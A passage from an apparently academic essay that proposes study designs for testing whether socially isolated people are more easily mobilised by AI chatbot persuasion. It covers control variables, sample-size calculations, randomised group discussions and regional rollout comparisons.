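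Reasonable controls would be wealth, general trust, trust in news together with media independence, public broadcasting, polarisation and social media use. The populist vote, which the framework includes, needs more care because it is very close to the harm the model is meant to explain. Researchers should use the vote from before the AI campaign. They should also measure civic density before populists gained ground, since populist governments may have weakened associations.

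Researchers would have to include each of these controls both on its own and multiplied by AI exposure. Suppose people in rich countries are harder to persuade because they are better educated, and rich countries also have more associations. Adding wealth only on its own would remove its effect on the general level of extremism, but *b*₃ would still include the resistance that came from education. With seven controls, the full model would have 18 unknowns, including the constant, which is as many as Humprecht and colleagues had countries. More respondents would not solve this, since Chan and colleagues had 91,061 but still only 46 values for each national condition.

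### An experiment with members and isolated people

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who talks to the chatbot. They would recruit equal numbers of people with no active memberships and people with several. Before any conversation, they would record which groups each person belongs to and how politically mixed those groups are. They would also record each person's friendships, loneliness, political discussions and any existing support for the cause.

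Half of each group would then have a persuasive conversation and half a neutral one. A few weeks later, the researchers would invite everyone to a public meeting about the cause and count who came. Giving up an evening is a bigger commitment than signing a petition, as participants did in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. The cause would have to be lawful, because no ethics board would let a chatbot recruit for an extremist movement. The researchers would therefore still have to assume that the result applied to extremism.

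The experiment would need a lot of people. Suppose one conversation moves isolated people's opinions by 0.40 standard deviations and members' by 0.32. The average, 0.36, is what Velez and colleagues found for a single open conversation, while the gap of 0.08 is invented. The calculation goes as follows:

1. There are four cells (isolated people and members, each with a persuasive or neutral conversation), with *n* people in each. Measured in standard deviations, the average for one cell has a variance of 1/*n*.
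2. The gap is the effect on isolated people minus the effect on members, so it depends on all four averages. Its variance is 4/*n* and its standard error is 2/√*n*.
3. For an 80 per cent chance of passing the usual 5 per cent test, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power.
4. Solving 0.08 = 2.8 × 2/√*n* gives √*n* = 70. Each cell therefore needs 4,900 people, and the experiment needs 19,600.
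5. If people's earlier attitudes explain three-quarters of the variance, only a quarter is left as noise. Each cell then needs 1,225 people, and the experiment needs 4,900.

The reduction in the last step is realistic for opinions. Velez and colleagues report a standard error for their open conversation that is about half what their sample size alone would give, which implies that participants' earlier answers explained roughly three-quarters of the variance. Earlier answers would be much worse at predicting who attends an evening meeting.

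Delay makes the gap harder to detect. In the separate trial about social media, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations in three weeks, so about 60 per cent of it remained. If the gap shrank by the same proportion, it would be 0.048 standard deviations. The table shows how many people would have to finish the experiment in each case.

| What researchers want to detect | People needed |
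|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.36 standard deviations | About 240 |
| A gap of 0.08 | 19,600 |
| A gap of 0.08, using earlier attitudes | 4,900 |
| A gap of 0.048 three weeks later, using earlier attitudes | About 13,600 |
| Attendance rising from 2 to 5 per cent among isolated people and from 2 to 4 among members | About 39,200 |

Researchers would have to recruit more people than this, because some drop out. About a fifth of the people in Velez and colleagues' main experiment did not complete the final survey. People who belong to no groups may also be the hardest to recruit and keep in the study. An experiment with 2,000 people could provide very clear evidence that a chatbot persuades but almost no evidence about Kornhauser's theory.

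Testing many characteristics at once also raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers test 14 unrelated characteristics and none of them matters, there is still about an even chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested 14 and corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence. A study of Kornhauser's theory should name active membership in advance as its main test and treat the rest as exploratory.

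Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to the chatbot, but not to spend twenty years in a union. If union members resist persuasion more, this might be because they follow politics more closely, so researchers would need to check whether the gap remains among people with similar education and political interest.

### From one person to a whole group

Even a clear result from this experiment could mislead if applied to places. Suppose AI mobilises 3 per cent of isolated people and 2 per cent of members, but each member it mobilises brings in two other people. A town of 1,000 people with 200 members would have 36 recruits, 28 mobilised directly and 8 brought in by members. A town of the same size with 800 members would have 54, with only 22 mobilised directly but 32 brought in by members. Kornhauser would be right that isolated people are easier to mobilise, but the town with more of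 them would have fewer recruits, contrary to his theory.

To find out whether members pass persuasion on or correct it, a second experiment could randomise whether people discuss an AI conversation with their own group. Researchers might recruit 300 existing groups, such as union branches, congregations and sports clubs, and divide them at random into three sets:

- In 100 groups, nobody has a persuasive conversation, and the next meeting includes a discussion of an unrelated subject.
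- In another 100, two members talk to the chatbot, and the next meeting discusses the unrelated subject.
- In the last 100, two members talk to the chatbot, and the next meeting discusses what it told them.

A few weeks later, the researchers would measure the opinions and actions of everyone in the 300 groups. Comparing the groups that discussed the chatbot with those that did not would show whether discussion spread its message to fellow members or corrected the two who had used it. Some people in the second set would mention the chatbot anyway, which would make the two sets more alike and any difference harder to see.

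This experiment could also examine the conditions on which the two theories disagree. Researchers would first record how mixed each group was, what position it took on the issue and whether its members thought the government could solve the problem. Berman's account implies that the message would spread most in groups whose members share a party and have given up on the government. Kornhauser would expect independent, mixed groups to correct it.

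Because members of a group influence one another, 6,000 people in 300 groups of 20 provide less information than 6,000 strangers. If 5 per cent of the variation in opinion lies between groups, the 6,000 people provide only about as much information as 3,100 strangers. Adding more groups would help more than adding more members to each.

### When AI arrives in some regions first

The third design would measure effects on whole regions. An AI service or campaign sometimes reaches one region before another, perhaps because a party's local branches adopt its texting system at different times or because a company adds languages one by one. Researchers could compare changes in the regions already reached with changes in those not yet reached.

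Suppose that where associations are few, an extremist party gains 3 members per 1,000 people in regions AI has already reached and 1 per 1,000 in regions it has not, so AI has added 2. Where associations are dense, the party gains 2 per 1,000 in the regions reached and 1 in the others, so AI has added 1. Subtracting the first effect from the second gives *b*₃ = −1, which would support Kornhauser's theory. Because the test compares each region with its own past, lasting differences such as wealth or an old political tradition cannot by themselves produce this result, though they could still affect how strongly people in a region respond to AI.

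Satyanath and colleagues applied much the same logic to Weimar Germany, where the source of persuasion was existing Nazi Party members instead of a chatbot. They found that each existing member brought in more recruits where clubs were denser. The link was close to zero in stable states outside Prussia, so a modern study should also choose regions that differ in how well they are governed.

A campaign will probably introduce AI first where it expects to do well, so its early regions may already have been moving towards it. Ideally the organisation would choose the order of the regions at random. Otherwise researchers should check that early and late regions were changing at the same rate before AI arrived. They should also avoid using regions reached long ago as the comparison, because AI's effect there may still be growing.

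Even after a service arrives, people choose whether to use it. Guingrich and Graziano note that people who seek out companion chatbots cite loneliness and unmet social needs among their reasons. A region with few associations might therefore see more harm because its residents talk to chatbots more, even if each conversation affects them no more than anyone else. More use and a stronger response to each conversation would both increase the damage, but only the stronger response would support Kornhauser's claim that isolated people are easier to mobilise. Researchers should therefore report the effect of the service's arrival separately from the effect per persuasive conversation.

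The number of users would be a poor measure of such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. They suggest that outside auditors could send a chatbot the same questions repeatedly to detect when its answers become more political. Auditors who did this from every region could date the start of a covert campaign, but only users' own records could show how many people it reached.
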